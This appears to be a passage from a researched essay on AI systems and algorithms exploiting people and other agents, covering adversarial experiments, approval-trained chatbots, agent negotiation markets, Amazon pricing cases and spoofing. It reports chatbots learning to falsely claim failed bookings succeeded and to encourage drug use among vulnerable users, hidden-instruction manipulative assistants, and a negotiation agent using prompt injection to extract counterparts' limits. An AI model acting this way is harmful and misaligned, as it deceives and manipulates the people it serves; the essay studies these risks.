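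Participants won about 25 of the 50 available rewards, no more than they would have won by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, and the rest averaged 24.6. The algorithm seems to have cost the people it steered most successfully about three cents each. The loss came from a predictable habit, but people may not concentrate much when so little money is at stake.

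Dezfouli and colleagues' second task tested self-control. In 350 quick trials, people had to press a key when they saw a common image and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the images. The 139 people who faced its sequence made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary caused the extra errors without seeing anyone's responses, mainly by placing more of the rare images late in the task, when people tended to make mistakes. It exploited people's lapses of attention rather than their learning, so this was not shaping.

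The third task was a trust game. In each of ten rounds, a human investor received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee then decided how much to return. An investor who sends $x$ and gets back a fraction $f$ of the tripled amount gains

$$3fx - x = x(3f - 1),$$

so investing pays only if the trustee returns more than a third.

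The researchers trained two adversaries to play the trustee, rewarding one for its own earnings and the other for making the two players' total earnings as equal as possible. The first began with high repayments, which encouraged people to invest. When someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% of the tripled amount to encourage larger investments. It later cut repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round, so investors lost everything they sent in that round.

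The fair adversary also repaid generously in the early rounds when investments were low. If an investor sends fewer than 5 units, the trustee ends the round with less than the investor even if it returns nothing, so the fair adversary also needed people to invest more. Once someone sent around 10 units, it returned about a third of the tripled amount, leaving each player with 20.

The selfish version, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than either the fair version or a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version, tested on 155, left the smallest gap between the players' earnings. Both used the same training procedure and model of human behaviour, so dual use here depended on the choice of reward.

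People generally invested less after a poor repayment, which gave them some protection in this game. The selfish adversary had to return enough money to win their trust before it could profit from it. But this defence depends on there being another round, so an adversary that knows when the game will end can keep everything it receives in the last one.

*Learning to Lie* (2025) used a similar sequence with teams of people. An AI assistant helped them honestly for ten rounds and then tried to mislead them for 15. One version chose its attacks using a neural network fitted to data on human behaviour, and the 13 teams that faced it scored significantly lower than the researchers had projected from their first ten rounds. The other used a psychological model of trust, and its effect on 12 teams was not statistically significant. The comparison is weaker than in the trust game because it relies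 on each team's own earlier rounds, so fatigue or harder questions could account for some of the drop.

### Chatbots trained on user approval

Companies can also train a program on its users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a chatbot learns from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They simulated all the users with other language models, which wrote the users' messages and rated the chatbot's replies.

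The researchers started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3. In each cycle, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it to produce more of what the users had liked and less of what they had disliked. When a booking tool failed, for example, users gave the chatbot bad ratings for admitting the error, and within a few cycles it began to claim that the booking had gone through.

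In a therapy setting, the researchers made only some users reward harmful encouragement, such as support for taking drugs. Even when these users made up just 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and give them this encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had programmed it to look for vulnerable people. Training for approval favours such targeting because ratings are highest when each user hears what that user will reward.

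The simulated users didn't learn from one conversation to the next, so this was exploitation without opponent shaping. It was also hard to prevent. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

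The importance of these results depends on whether real users reward manipulation, and later evidence is mixed. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against those values. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more thumbs-up than average to those with moderate or severe potential for any of these harms.

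Williams and colleagues had assumed this pattern of approval for some users. But Sharma and colleagues observed single conversations and seldom knew what the user did afterwards. Their study also doesn't show that training on ratings caused the behaviour.

Experiments on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter and agree with users, have had less consistent results. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that people felt less respected by a chatbot instructed to be objective than by more agreeable versions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports, by contrast, that users found an especially sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were somewhat less willing to use it again. If most users react this way, training chatbots on user approval will not make them increasingly flattering.

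Conlon and Schwardmann also measured how the advice affected people's decisions. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, which included investing money and sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a user's initial leaning than against it, yet people who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. The especially sycophantic version reduced this effect but didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

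Chatbots can covertly steer people into harmful choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral assistant or to one of two manipulative assistants, which had hidden instructions to steer them towards a harmful option. In scenarios about emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases with either manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In scenarios about purchases, they did so in about 60% of cases with the manipulative assistants and roughly a third with the neutral one. Giving a manipulative assistant a list of psychological tactics made little difference to how often people switched.

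These choices were hypothetical, and people might check advice more carefully before spending their own money. But most participants didn't seem to realise they needed to. More than three quarters of those who talked to a manipulative assistant called it helpful. In the purchase scenarios, only 13% of those who used the version without the list of tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) likewise found that most novices working on a technical problem didn't notice how a sycophantic chatbot was affecting them. People who are willing to punish unfairness are still unlikely to punish manipulation they don't notice.

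None of these experiments trained a chatbot on real users' ratings and then checked whether it had learned to single out the most susceptible users. Average results could easily miss such behaviour. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, Williams and colleagues' chatbot scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the harmful training. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, 2% of the participants would be 30 people, and serious harm to them might barely change the overall figures.

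## Markets in which AI agents bargain for people

Someone who hands a whole purchase to an AI agent may see only the item and the price. That makes it harder to tell that a better deal was available than if they had asked a chatbot for advice, which they could at least read. Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to handle supplier deals at scale, according to MIT Sloan's press release *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Researchers have also had agents bargain with one another, in one case over people's actual belongings.

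### Project Deal

For *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees in December 2025 and gave each of them $100 to spend in a week-long market for second-hand goods. Its AI model, Claude, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform without consulting the employees again.

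Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Only one version was real, and it used Opus throughout. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met to swap the goods.

The table shows the effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the model made no difference.

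| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two more deals is a large difference, since the average person in the real market took part in only five or six. Most of the additional deals were probably purchases, because people listed about eight items each, and raising each item's chance of selling by 6.6 percentage points adds only about half a sale. More purchases aren't necessarily good for the owner. In the real market, one agent bought its owner the same snowboard he already had.

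The price differences are easier to interpret. Anthropic compared prices for the same item under different models, using the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. The median price was $12 and the mean was about $20, so each gap was roughly an eighth of the mean. In the most striking example, one seller's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the selling agent and $38 with Haiku. Opening prices explain part of the gap for a lab-grown ruby. Opus asked for $60 and competing buyers pushed the price to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and settled for $35.

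Anthropic warns that these figures could overstate how much better Opus was at bargaining. The agents chose their own trading partners, so Opus may simply have found better opportunities. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, in a market the company had deliberately kept uncompetitive. Newer models have since overtaken both models in the experiment. Latent Space's *Claude Code's Next Era* (2026) lists Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 among Anthropic's later releases, and the gap between current large and small models could be wider or narrower.

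The price gaps in Project Deal reflect a difference in the agents' ability and are not evidence of opponent shaping. Nobody trained an agent to influence how another one learned, and the gaps appear in single sales, where the other side has little time to learn. Some deals may still have been exploitative in the broader sense. Haiku could have held out for more than $38, and the sale through Opus suggests that the buyer's agent would have paid more. But the experiment doesn't show whether the stronger agents exploited a particular, predictable flaw.

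### Losses that people did not notice

More worryingly, people with the weaker agent seemed unaware that they had done worse. After the trading, Anthropic asked participants to rate the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant an even deal and either extreme meant that one side had lost out. The average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents.

Participants also ranked the four sets of purchases and sales their agents had made. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus had done and 11 preferred what Haiku had done. A split that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. But the sample was too small to detect a moderate preference, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to favour Opus to reach the usual threshold for significance.

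A less troubling explanation for these results is that people might reasonably have cared more about which items they got than about the money they lost. Going by the average price gaps, someone who made five deals through Haiku would have lost only about $13. Haiku may also have picked some items they liked better.

Even so, the participants were better placed to notice than most customers would be. They had seen the results of all four markets before ranking them, although they didn't know which model had produced which. A real customer would see one price and have nothing to compare it with. This undermines two possible defences against the harm. If a deal looks fair, people can't punish an unfair partner, as the students did when they faced extortionate programs, and they have no reason to replace an agent that seems to be doing well.

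### The book swap

In September 2026, Anthropic published *Project Swap*, a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then traded on an open floor to get everyone a book they would enjoy.

The participants also ranked ten books themselves so that the researchers could check how well the agents understood their preferences. An agent's ranking agreed with its owner's on 61% of the 45 possible pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but the agents still got 39% of the pairs wrong. The company concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, rather than because they traded badly. The duplicate snowboard in the earlier experiment seems to have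 had the same cause. An owner can therefore do badly even when nobody has taken advantage of the agent.

Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected an agent's results more than its instructions did. According to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report based on a *Financial Times* story, agents told to be tough and ruthless did slightly better. Some of the more cooperative agents made concessions, such as accepting books that the people they represented had ranked lower, so that every agent could get one.

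In Project Deal, by contrast, aggressive instructions had no significant effect:

- Items from aggressive sellers were about 5 percentage points more likely to sell, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.43).
- When those items did sell, they fetched about $6 more, but these sellers had also named asking prices that were about $26 higher. After Anthropic allowed for that, the advantage shrank to around $1 and was no longer significant.
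- Aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more than others, again within the range of chance.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. In Project Deal, the participants chose their own instructions, and each market ran only once or twice with a given mix of models. An experiment of that size could easily miss a slight advantage that shows up over dozens of reruns. Anthropic also acknowledges some tension between its result and a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, which found that people's prompting strategies affected how their agents performed.

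The concessions in the book swap are harder to judge. An employee swapping books with colleagues might be happy to take a second choice so that everyone gets a book, and one participant in Project Deal asked not to come across as a haggler. But the same generosity would be a weakness in a deal with a company that did not intend to return it. Piche and colleagues' greedy agents exploited a similar excessive cooperativeness in GPT-OSS-120B. Whether a concession serves the owner depends on who benefits and on what the owner would have wanted, which an agent may not know after a five-minute chat.

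### Warm and dominant agents

A much larger experiment shows more clearly which bargaining styles succeed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents took part in 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each agent faced every other twice in each scenario.

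In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over a chair, so any gain for one side was a loss for the other. The other two scenarios, a rental agreement and an employment contract, each had several terms to settle, so both sides could gain by giving way on the terms they cared about less. For example, a tenant might accept a longer lease in return for an earlier move-in date.

The researchers used the language model GPT-4.5 to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic to the other side's needs, and dominance meant being firm and pressing one's own. The same instructions could score high on both.

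Warmer agents earned more for themselves in all the scenarios and created more joint value in the two contract negotiations, mostly because they reached agreement more often. When the contract negotiations did end in a deal, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones. Dominant agents did better when they reached a deal but were more prone to deadlock.

An agent can get worse terms in each deal and still earn more overall. Suppose a warm agent closes 90 of 100 negotiations and earns 40 points per deal, while a dominant one closes 60 and earns 50 per deal. The warm agent finishes with 3,600 points and the dominant one with 3,000. A principal with only one important contract to negotiate might judge the two differently, depending on how bad it would be to walk away with nothing.

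Dominance helped agents in the haggling over the chair, even after counting the negotiations that failed, but an agent could be too dominant. MIT Sloan describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to win by ruthless tactics without regard to fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, so it struggled to claim much value. The students who refused to cooperate with extortionate programs had a similar effect, although here the refusals came from software.

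Another successful agent, "Therapist 2.0", had instructions to build rapport and listen carefully, then use everything it learned "to get every drop of value you can out of this deal". Its counterparts tended to reach agreement with it and rated the experience well. These counterparts were AI agents, but Vaccaro and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation (0.58) between such ratings and human ones. A pleasant negotiation is therefore a poor sign that the terms were good, which fits with how little Project Deal's participants noticed.

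Warmth itself may not have caused the better results in the competition. People wrote whatever instructions they liked, and those who asked for warmth may have written better instructions in other ways. In the transcripts, warm agents asked more questions, expressed more gratitude and used more positive language. All three were associated with reaching a deal, which suggests how warmth could have helped.

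### Tactics that turn an agent against its principal

The overall winner, "NegoMate", beat its rivals mainly by preparing well. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, it worked through its goals, how much each issue mattered and when it should walk away. A human negotiator could do the same, but not that many times without becoming less thorough.

Another high-scoring agent, which was especially good at claiming value, used *prompt injection* to get its counterparts to reveal private information about what they would accept. Prompt injection means placing text in a message so that the agent reading it mistakes the text for a legitimate instruction.

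Suppose a seller will accept anything above $60 and a buyer will pay up to $100. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle at $80. If the buyer's agent reveals its limit, the seller can insist on $99, and the buyer pays $19 more. This is exploitation, because the buyer loses money through a flaw in how its agent handles messages.

Tricking a bargaining agent with a manipulative message differs from opponent shaping because the victim doesn't have to learn anything, so the trick can work in the first conversation. But it is easier to fix, because a developer who discovers it can train the next version to ignore such messages. Shaping relies on the agent adapting to its partner, and an agent that doesn't adapt may lose the benefits of cooperation.

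Vaccaro and colleagues first reported these results in March 2025, and current models may be harder to fool. An agent can also be too suspicious and turn down honest offers. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic, as part of its work on negotiation norms, is weighing how wary its agents should be of their counterparts.

People devised the tactics used in the competition, but agents may increasingly discover their own. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) built a simulated bargaining environment in which each side has private information and binding offers are separate from ordinary messages, so a program can score the results. They used it to run 15,000 negotiations among five frontier models. They also designed it for training open-weight models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to repeat whatever earned a high score. Shapers in the earlier simulations learned extortion this way.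 A bargaining model rewarded only for its own payoff would also have an incentive to look for weaknesses, though it might not find any that work outside the simulator.

### Price gaps and broken budgets

Having a weaker agent seems to cost buyers less in ordinary retail than it did in Project Deal. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents of different strengths negotiate consumer purchases with one another. According to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than they would have with equally capable agents. In Project Deal, the gap for buyers was about 12% of the mean price. One likely reason is that a new phone, unlike a broken bike or a homemade painting, has a well-known retail price to anchor the negotiation.

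An agent's own mistakes can cost far more than a 2% disadvantage, which comes to only $20 on a $1,000 phone. In one of the study's negotiations, a buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that normally cost $1,000. The agent talked the price down to $900 and bought the phone, which put the buyer $400 over budget.

The seller may have done nothing wrong in that case. But a seller that deals with thousands of agents could notice that some of them treat a discount as a reason to ignore their budget, and could exploit this mistake by raising its opening prices to make the discounts look bigger. A fixed spending limit in the payment system would prevent the worst of these losses even if the agents' judgement didn't improve.

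The stakes could be much higher for businesses. Stanford HAI notes that suppliers with limited resources could lose millions as Fortune 500 companies automate their supply-chain negotiations. A small supplier is in much the same position as Haiku's users, except that it may negotiate with the same large buyer every year, which would also make opponent shaping possible.

### The case that agents protect buyers

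These studies mostly compare one agent with another, but many people don't bargain at all. They pay the listed price, let subscriptions renew and never ask for refunds they are owed. Firms profit from this inattention, and an agent that checks every bill could reduce those profits even if it were a mediocre negotiator. In the all-Opus market, the seller's agent asked for about $75 for the broken bike, and the buyer's agent got it for $65. A buyer who hated haggling might have paid the $75. The seller who got only $38 through Haiku still sold an unwanted bike without any effort.

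On this view, an agent only has to do better than its owner would have done without it, after allowing for the time it saves, even if better agents are available. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that demand for agents will depend partly on how users trade off decision quality against effort.

There is good evidence that agents can negotiate well enough to be useful. *PieArena* (2026) found that frontier models negotiate at the level of MBA students, drawing on more than 25,000 negotiations by agents and 167 sessions between people at an elite business school. Agents may also withstand pressure better than people. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that they can stay warm towards a hostile counterpart and firm in the face of emotional appeals, and that one bad encounter doesn't affect how they approach the next. Sales tactics that rely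 on guilt or exhaustion would therefore be less effective.

People also seem to want the service. In Project Deal's survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for an agent like the one they had used. But the respondents were employees of an AI company, and most probably didn't know how much better or worse they could have done.

According to 凤凰网, Vaccaro says that capable models could give professional-level negotiating skills to people who have never had the time or money to learn them or hire a negotiator. She also says that the models could widen existing differences in bargaining power if the best agents go mainly to those with the most resources. Large companies could also afford to practise against the popular consumer models, while few customers could practise against the companies' agents.

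The protective case also assumes that owners will pay attention to their agents. Someone who doesn't check a subscription price may not check whether an agent has negotiated a good one, and Project Deal suggests that such a person wouldn't easily notice the difference. Sellers could then shift from distracting customers to influencing their shopping agents. Anthropic raises this possibility and compares it to the way online shops already compete for human attention.

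Little research has measured how much agents protect the people they represent. Neither of Anthropic's experiments included a market in which people bargained for themselves, and in both, the other side was a colleague's agent rather than a profit-seeking company. A direct test would randomly assign shoppers to buy from real firms either themselves or through an agent. It would also have to run long enough for the firms to adapt, since an agent that saves its owner money in the first month may save much less once sellers learn how it bargains.

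## Pricing and trading programs already in use

Online shops used programs to react to each other's prices long before people had AI agents to shop for them. A firm that can predict how another firm's program will react has a reason to steer that program. The best-documented allegation of such steering concerns Amazon.

### Project Nessie

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2023) alleges in a complaint against Amazon that the company began testing in the early 2010s whether other shops' pricing programs copied its own prices. The complaint quotes Amazon's finding that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price".

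According to the FTC, Amazon then built a program code-named Project Nessie. For each product, Nessie predicted how likely the cheapest rival shop was to follow a price rise. Amazon normally matched the lowest price it found elsewhere, but when Nessie predicted the rival would follow, Amazon raised its price instead. If the rival did follow, Amazon kept the higher price.

Some rivals took a while to follow Amazon's price increases, and Amazon was more expensive until they did. The FTC says Amazon considered the increases worthwhile if rivals followed at least 20% of the time. The invented figures below show how such a low success rate could be profitable. Each shop buys the product for $18.

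| Prices | Amazon's weekly sales and profit | Rival's weekly sales and profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $20 | 50 units, $100 | 50 units, $100 |
| Amazon charges $22, rival stays at $20 | 20 units, $80 | 75 units, $150 |
| Both charge $22 | 45 units, $180 | 45 units, $180 |

Amazon gains $80 a week if the rival matches its price increase and loses $20 if it doesn't, so one success offsets four failures. When both shops charge $22, Amazon's revenue falls from $1,000 to $990, but its profit rises. The FTC alleges that Nessie had the same effect in 2015, reducing Amazon's sales revenue but adding $363 million to its profit.

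The FTC's complaint cites Amazon's own calculations that Nessie earned Amazon over $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018. In April 2018 alone, customers spent almost $194 million on more than 8 million items at prices Nessie had set. The FTC argues that shoppers lost more than these figures show, because the figures leave out what shoppers overpaid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

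Amazon disputes this account. According to Insurance Journal (2023), its spokesman Tim Doyle said that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool and that it was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. He also told Search Engine Land (*Amazon's 'secret ad pricing scheme' revealed in previously redacted documents*) that Nessie covered only some products and "didn't work as intended", so Amazon scrapped it. The FTC had already alleged that Amazon used Nessie on products it was selling at a profit, and quoted a senior executive who asked in January 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie", more than two years after the company had paused it. But the FTC chose these quotations to support its case, and a court has yet to hear the full evidence.

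Even if the allegations are true, Nessie wasn't opponent shaping in the strict sense. A program that copies Amazon's price doesn't need to learn anything, so the tactic would work just as well on a rival whose program never changed. Amazon acted more like the Stackelberg leader in the proofs, committing to a price because it could predict how rivals would respond. People also came up with the tactic and switched it on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019, while Nessie predicted where it would work.

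The rivals probably weren't exploited either. In the example, the rival makes $180 by following Amazon's price increase and $150 by staying at $20, and Amazon might soon return to $20 anyway. Following was a good decision for the rival's owner, but shoppers paid higher prices as a result.

### Teaching rivals not to discount

Amazon's ordinary price-matching program, also described in the same complaint, looks more like shaping. The FTC alleges that the program copied rivals' price cuts and increases to the penny and never undercut them. Jeff Wilke, then head of Amazon's consumer business, called this a "game theory approach" and predicted that "prices will go up". Amazon would match a rival's price cut almost immediately, so the cut would bring in few new customers and reduce the rival's margin. The FTC says Amazon "taught its rivals" that discounting doesn't pay.

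This passes the rough check for shaping, because the advantage depends on the other side's learning. If rivals had never drawn that lesson, they would have kept discounting, and Amazon would have kept giving up margin to match them. The learners were probably managers as much as programs. In 2017 Walmart began offering discounts to online customers who collected their orders from its stores. The FTC alleges that Amazon's matching created what an internal Amazon document called a "financial disincentive" for Walmart, and that Walmart discounted hundreds of thousands fewer products than it had planned. Another retailer, Zulily, responded to the matching by cutting prices further, then dropped the affected products from its site.

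It is harder to say than with Nessie whether shoppers lost overall. They gained each time Amazon matched a discount but lost when rivals stopped offering discounts, and nobody can directly observe discounts that were never offered. Rivals may have lost business too, but giving up on discounts was sensible if Amazon was always going to match them, so by the earlier test Amazon's matching was hard bargaining rather than exploitation.

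The court hasn't ruled on any of these claims. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that the FTC and Amazon answered each other's main pretrial requests on November 25, 2026, and that replies are due on December 23. Judge John Chun is due to hear the case in Seattle without a jury from March 29, 2027, but that date could still move. According to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*, the two sides have argued over whether delays to a related California case should push it back. The FTC and the states suing with it also claim that Amazon's pricing rules cost consumers more than $11 billion a year, but that estimate doesn't measure Nessie's effect.

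### Repricing tools

Smaller sellers can use repricing tools, programs that automatically change a seller's prices as competitors change theirs. Leon Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* measures the tools' effects with a large e-commerce data set and an event study, which compares prices before and after a seller starts using a tool.

At first, sellers that adopted a repricing tool cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. The companies that make the tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. Where a product had fewer than six serious competitors, a resetting strategy eventually raised competitors' prices and market prices by 11.4%. If both effects occurred in the same market, a $20 product would fall to about $18.07 and then rise to about $20.13, and shoppers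 would lose what they had gained.

A simplified example shows why resetting works. Sellers A and B each pay $10 for a product, and one customer buys from the cheaper seller after every price change. Each seller's program undercuts the other's price by $1, but A's program raises its price back to $20 when B's price reaches $13.

| Price change | Who makes the sale | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| A raises its price to $20 | B, at $13 | $3 |
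| B moves to $19 | B, at $19 | $9 |
| A cuts to $18 | A, at $18 | $8 |
| B cuts to $17 | B, at $17 | $7 |
| A cuts to $16 | A, at $16 | $6 |
| B cuts to $15 | B, at $15 | $5 |
| A cuts to $14 | A, at $14 | $4 |
| B cuts to $13 | B, at $13 | $3 |

The cycle then repeats. Over these eight sales, A earns $18 and B earns $27. If both programs had undercut each other to $11 and stayed there, each would have earned about $4. B gains more than A, even though A is steering B, and customers pay for both gains. B's program again follows a fixed rule, so A profits without changing how B learns.

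The result resembles collusion because both owners are better off. If B's program had no minimum price, A could instead exploit it by listing a single unit at $6, waiting for B to drop to $5, and buying a hundred units from B. B's owner would lose $500, and A could resell the stock at the normal price. A price floor prevents this. The Sling, a website on competition policy, lists similar floors among the strategies that repricing tools share. Floors can also help sellers avoid price wars, at their customers' expense.

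The Sling argues that pricing tools can identify one another from their behaviour, for example when a seller's price changes every 15 minutes, and can then settle on compatible strategies without any agreement. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that even without such coordination, a single firm with a better pricing algorithm can raise prices in a competitive market. Shoppers may therefore be harmed even when nobody has colluded and no program's owner has lost money.

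The 11.4% figure could understate the long-run danger. In Musolff's model of two competing programs, one undercuts down to a minimum price, while the other undercuts to a lower limit and then raises its price to an upper limit. The model implies that the average price over such a cycle would equal the monopoly price. But these cycles were still relatively rare in the data, even among products where at least one seller used a repricing tool.

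Learning programs can also push prices down. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, Zhao and Berman (2025) find that when shoppers have trouble comparing products, programs that set both prices and advertising bids can learn to bid less against each other for ads. The savings lead to prices below the competitive level, and both sellers and shoppers gain. The programs learned this tactic themselves, in simulation. The study also finds supporting patterns on Amazon, but the researchers inferred which sellers used algorithms from how closely their prices moved together, according to Zhao's slides on the work.

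### Amazon's advertising auctions

A second FTC lawsuit describes something closer to exploitation, because the bidders themselves were allegedly overcharged. Sellers on Amazon bid for advertising space in search results. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states alleged that Amazon told these advertisers they were in a second-price auction, where the winner pays just enough to beat the next bidder, but secretly charged many of them more.

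The alleged surcharge took the form of a "soft reserve price", which Amazon introduced in 2019 and describes as an estimate of what the advertising space is worth. A winner who bids above the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, while one who bids below it still gets the space but pays the full bid. According to PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*, the FTC alleges that Amazon applied the surcharge after the auction had produced a winner and a runner-up.

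Suppose an advertiser bids $2 for a click that is worth $2 to it, and $1.21 is enough to beat the next bidder. In an ordinary second-price auction, the advertiser pays $1.21 and gains 79 cents. With a soft reserve of $2.50, it pays its full $2 bid and gains nothing. If it had bid $1.30, it would still have won and paid $1.30, setting aside the relevance scores that Amazon also uses to rank ads. An advertiser that understood the rules would therefore bid less than the click was worth.

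The FTC says many advertisers believed Amazon's description of the auction and so didn't lower their bids. It alleges that winning bidders for the main type of ad paid their full bid 30% to 40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% of the time in 2024, and that the scheme brought in tens of billions of dollars. Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* covers newly revealed allegations, including that price increases of up to 250% added $87 million to revenue worldwide.

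Amazon replies that advertisers respond to results rather than to descriptions of an auction. It says many use automated bidding tools, and 80% of bid changes on ads that received clicks came within a day of an earlier change. Amazon also says the average cost per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 while the average winning bid fell by half, and that advertisers never paid more than they had bid.

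Those last figures don't show whether advertisers lost money. If the price stayed level while bids halved, winners were paying roughly twice as large a share of their bids as before, assuming both averages cover the same ads. That is consistent with the FTC's claim that they increasingly paid their full bid. The two sides disagree about why bids fell and what clicks would have cost without the soft reserve. Amazon says its ranking system came to favour relevant ads over high bids and that this saved advertisers money. Bids may also have fallen partly because advertisers learned to bid less as their costs rose. Advertisers may have been overcharged even if the price stayed level, since it might otherwise have fallen.

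If the FTC is right, this was exploitation. Advertisers could have tried lower bids without hindsight, and the complaint quotes an Amazon employee who wrote that "the benefit to Amazon comes at the cost of advertisers". It's less clear that it was opponent shaping, because the alleged scheme relied mainly on a false description, which would fool an advertiser that never learned from its results. But one allegation resembles shaping. The FTC says Amazon raised the surcharges gradually before busy shopping days so that advertisers wouldn't notice and lower their bids.

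Amazon's defence makes shaping easier to imagine, because bidding programs that respond to results are the kind of learner that Braverman and colleagues showed a seller could manipulate by changing its minimum prices. Fast adjustment may protect an advertiser from a misleading description, but not from a seller that plans for how the program will adjust. The FTC's public summary does not describe any such plan.

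### Spoofing in financial markets

Spoofing means placing orders in a financial market while intending to cancel them, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Michael Coscia, a futures trader, was the first person convicted under a 2010 US law against it. The federal appeals court in Chicago set out the facts in *United States v. Coscia* (2017).

Coscia hired a programmer to write two trading programs, who testified that Coscia wanted them to act "like a decoy". To sell a few contracts slightly above the market price, a program placed a small sell order and then several large buy orders at rising prices just below it. Other traders, many of them also using programs, took the large orders for real demand and bought from him. His program then cancelled the large orders and did the same in reverse to buy the contracts back more cheaply. The whole process took about two-thirds of a second.

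Over roughly ten weeks in 2011, Coscia's programs placed more than 450,000 large orders and made him about $1.4 million, or roughly $3 per large order. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, traders filled 35.61% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. This gap and the programmer's testimony helped show what he intended. The sentencing court couldn't reasonably work out the victims' losses, so it used his profit as a measure of the harm. It sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence.

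The other side of each trade paid more or received less than it would have without the false orders, but its program may not have been defective. Large orders usually carry information about demand, so a program that reacts to them may decide well on average. A program that reacted to the same pattern of false orders thousands of times is a stronger example of a flawed program being exploited, but only if it could have told false orders from real ones in a fraction of a second, on an exchange where traders don't see each other's names.

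Spoofing is more like the belief shaping in Avalon than the seller's scheme in the opening case, because it changes what other programs infer from the current market without needing to change their habits lastingly. A person designed this version, but a program that learned by trial and error to make a profit might discover the tactic on its own. Some researchers therefore try to train trading programs not to spoof.

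### What the record can and can't reveal

Prices alone would have revealed little about Nessie's purpose. If two shops raise their prices a day apart, one may have followed the other, or a supplier may have raised its prices for both. The FTC could allege more because it had the legal power to demand internal documents. In the advertising case, Amazon says the agency reviewed about 1.5 million pages over six years. Most researchers don't have that access, and Zhao and Berman even had to guess which sellers were using algorithms.

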